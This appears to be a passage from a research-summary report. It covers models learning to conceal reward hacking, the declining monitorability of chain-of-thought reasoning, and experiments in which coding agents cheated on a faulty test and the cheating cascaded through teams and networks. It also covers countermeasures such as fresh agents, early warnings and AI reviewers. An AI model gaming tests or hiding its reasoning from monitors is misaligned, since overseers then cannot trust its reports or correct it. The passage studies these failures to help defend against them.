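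Leaving a model's reasoning ungraded may not prevent it from learning to hide reward hacking. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, cites an experiment in which researchers penalized only a model's final actions. The model still learned to conceal its hacking, and did so on new tasks too. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) lists several possible reasons, including that the same model writes both the reasoning and the answer, so training that changes one can change the other.

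Ordinary progress may have a similar effect. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) measured how well models solve problems without writing out their reasoning, and how much they can control the reasoning they do write. Base models that predict text more accurately did better without written reasoning. Reinforcement learning and training on model-written text could increase control. The researchers call both measures imperfect, but expect more capable models to be harder to monitor through their reasoning.

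Developers may also learn of such a change late. Cheng reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro, an earlier Google model, had more control over its reasoning than any model that was current in October 2026. Nobody knew this when Google released the model, because the test did not exist yet.

### Cheating that spreads among agents

Vaid's own experiments tested AI agents that work in teams and can read one another's work. The agents received programming problems in which one of the visible tests expected a wrong answer, so correct code would always fail it. They were not allowed to use tricks such as writing code that recognizes the test, and were supposed to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent counted as cheating if it made the faulty test pass. Most of the 17 experiments used one model, GPT-5.6 Luna.

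When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of the code each teammate had submitted in the previous round. Code was automatically labeled accepted if it passed the visible tests and rejected if it didn't. After a cheat appeared in the record as accepted, 94% of the agents who saw it cheated too, compared with 4% when the record contained only honest work.

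This is a cascading failure, because one agent's cheating led others to cheat. The comparison with honest records makes that fairly clear, since removing the first failure nearly always prevented the next.

The experiments also contained a common cause. In the first round, when the record was still empty, 33% of the team agents cheated, compared with 7% of agents working alone. Vaid attributes the difference to a sentence that only the teams received, which told agents that their work would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. When single agents received that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents that had an empty record and did not receive it. The sentence affected every agent directly, and the cascade then spread the cheating to agents that might otherwise not have cheated.

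A manager who assumed that agents fail independently would badly underestimate how often they all cheat. If each agent cheats 7% of the time, three independent agents would all cheat about 0.03% of the time. If they worked in turn, and each saw the previous agent's accepted cheat, all three would cheat about 6% of the time (0.07 × 0.94 × 0.94), roughly 180 times as often. This is only a rough guide, because the 7% and 94% rates come from different experiments.

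Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, with one planted cheater in each. Every agent could see the code of six neighbors, and none of it was labeled as accepted. Where honest agents stayed silent, the share of cheaters rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbor, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

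#### Ways to interrupt the spread

The usual remedy for a cascade is to cut the connection, and the experiments provide some support for this. Agents who had seen an accepted cheat went on to cheat on a new problem 70% of the time when they continued in the same conversation. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39%, close to the 32% among agents who had never seen a cheat. In the networks, none of the 3,055 agents cheated on the second problem.

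Warnings from honest agents also helped, but mainly when they came early. After reading a warning in the team chat, 20% of agents cheated when the cheat had no label, compared with 82% when it was already recorded as accepted. An automatic check that accepts a cheat may therefore undermine warnings that a developer adds as a further layer.

In one experiment, rejecting cheats did not stop them from spreading. An AI reviewer read each submission and approved only one of 172 cheats, but the rejected code stayed in the team's shared record, and 59 of the 172 agents who then saw it cheated. Vaid suggests that removing rejected cheats from the record might stop the spread, but did not test this.

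The reviewer was the same model as the agents it reviewed, so its record is evidence about layers that share a base model. It recognized cheating reliably even though copies of it cheated. The agents were willing to break the rule, but this shared flaw did not stop the reviewer from detecting violations. A shared base model is more dangerous when the model can't recognize the error, as when an AI judge accepts a wrong answer that it would also have given.

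Using different models might also interrupt a cascade. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, while every OpenAI model that Vaid tested cheated more when it could see such a cheat than when it couldn't. But Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied such cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did, so a developer can't assume that one company's models will always cheat less.

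Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem that no agent could complete honestly. Agents in ordinary work would usually have an honest way to succeed, which should make them less likely to cheat. They may also work for much longer, leaving many more entries in the record for others to copy.
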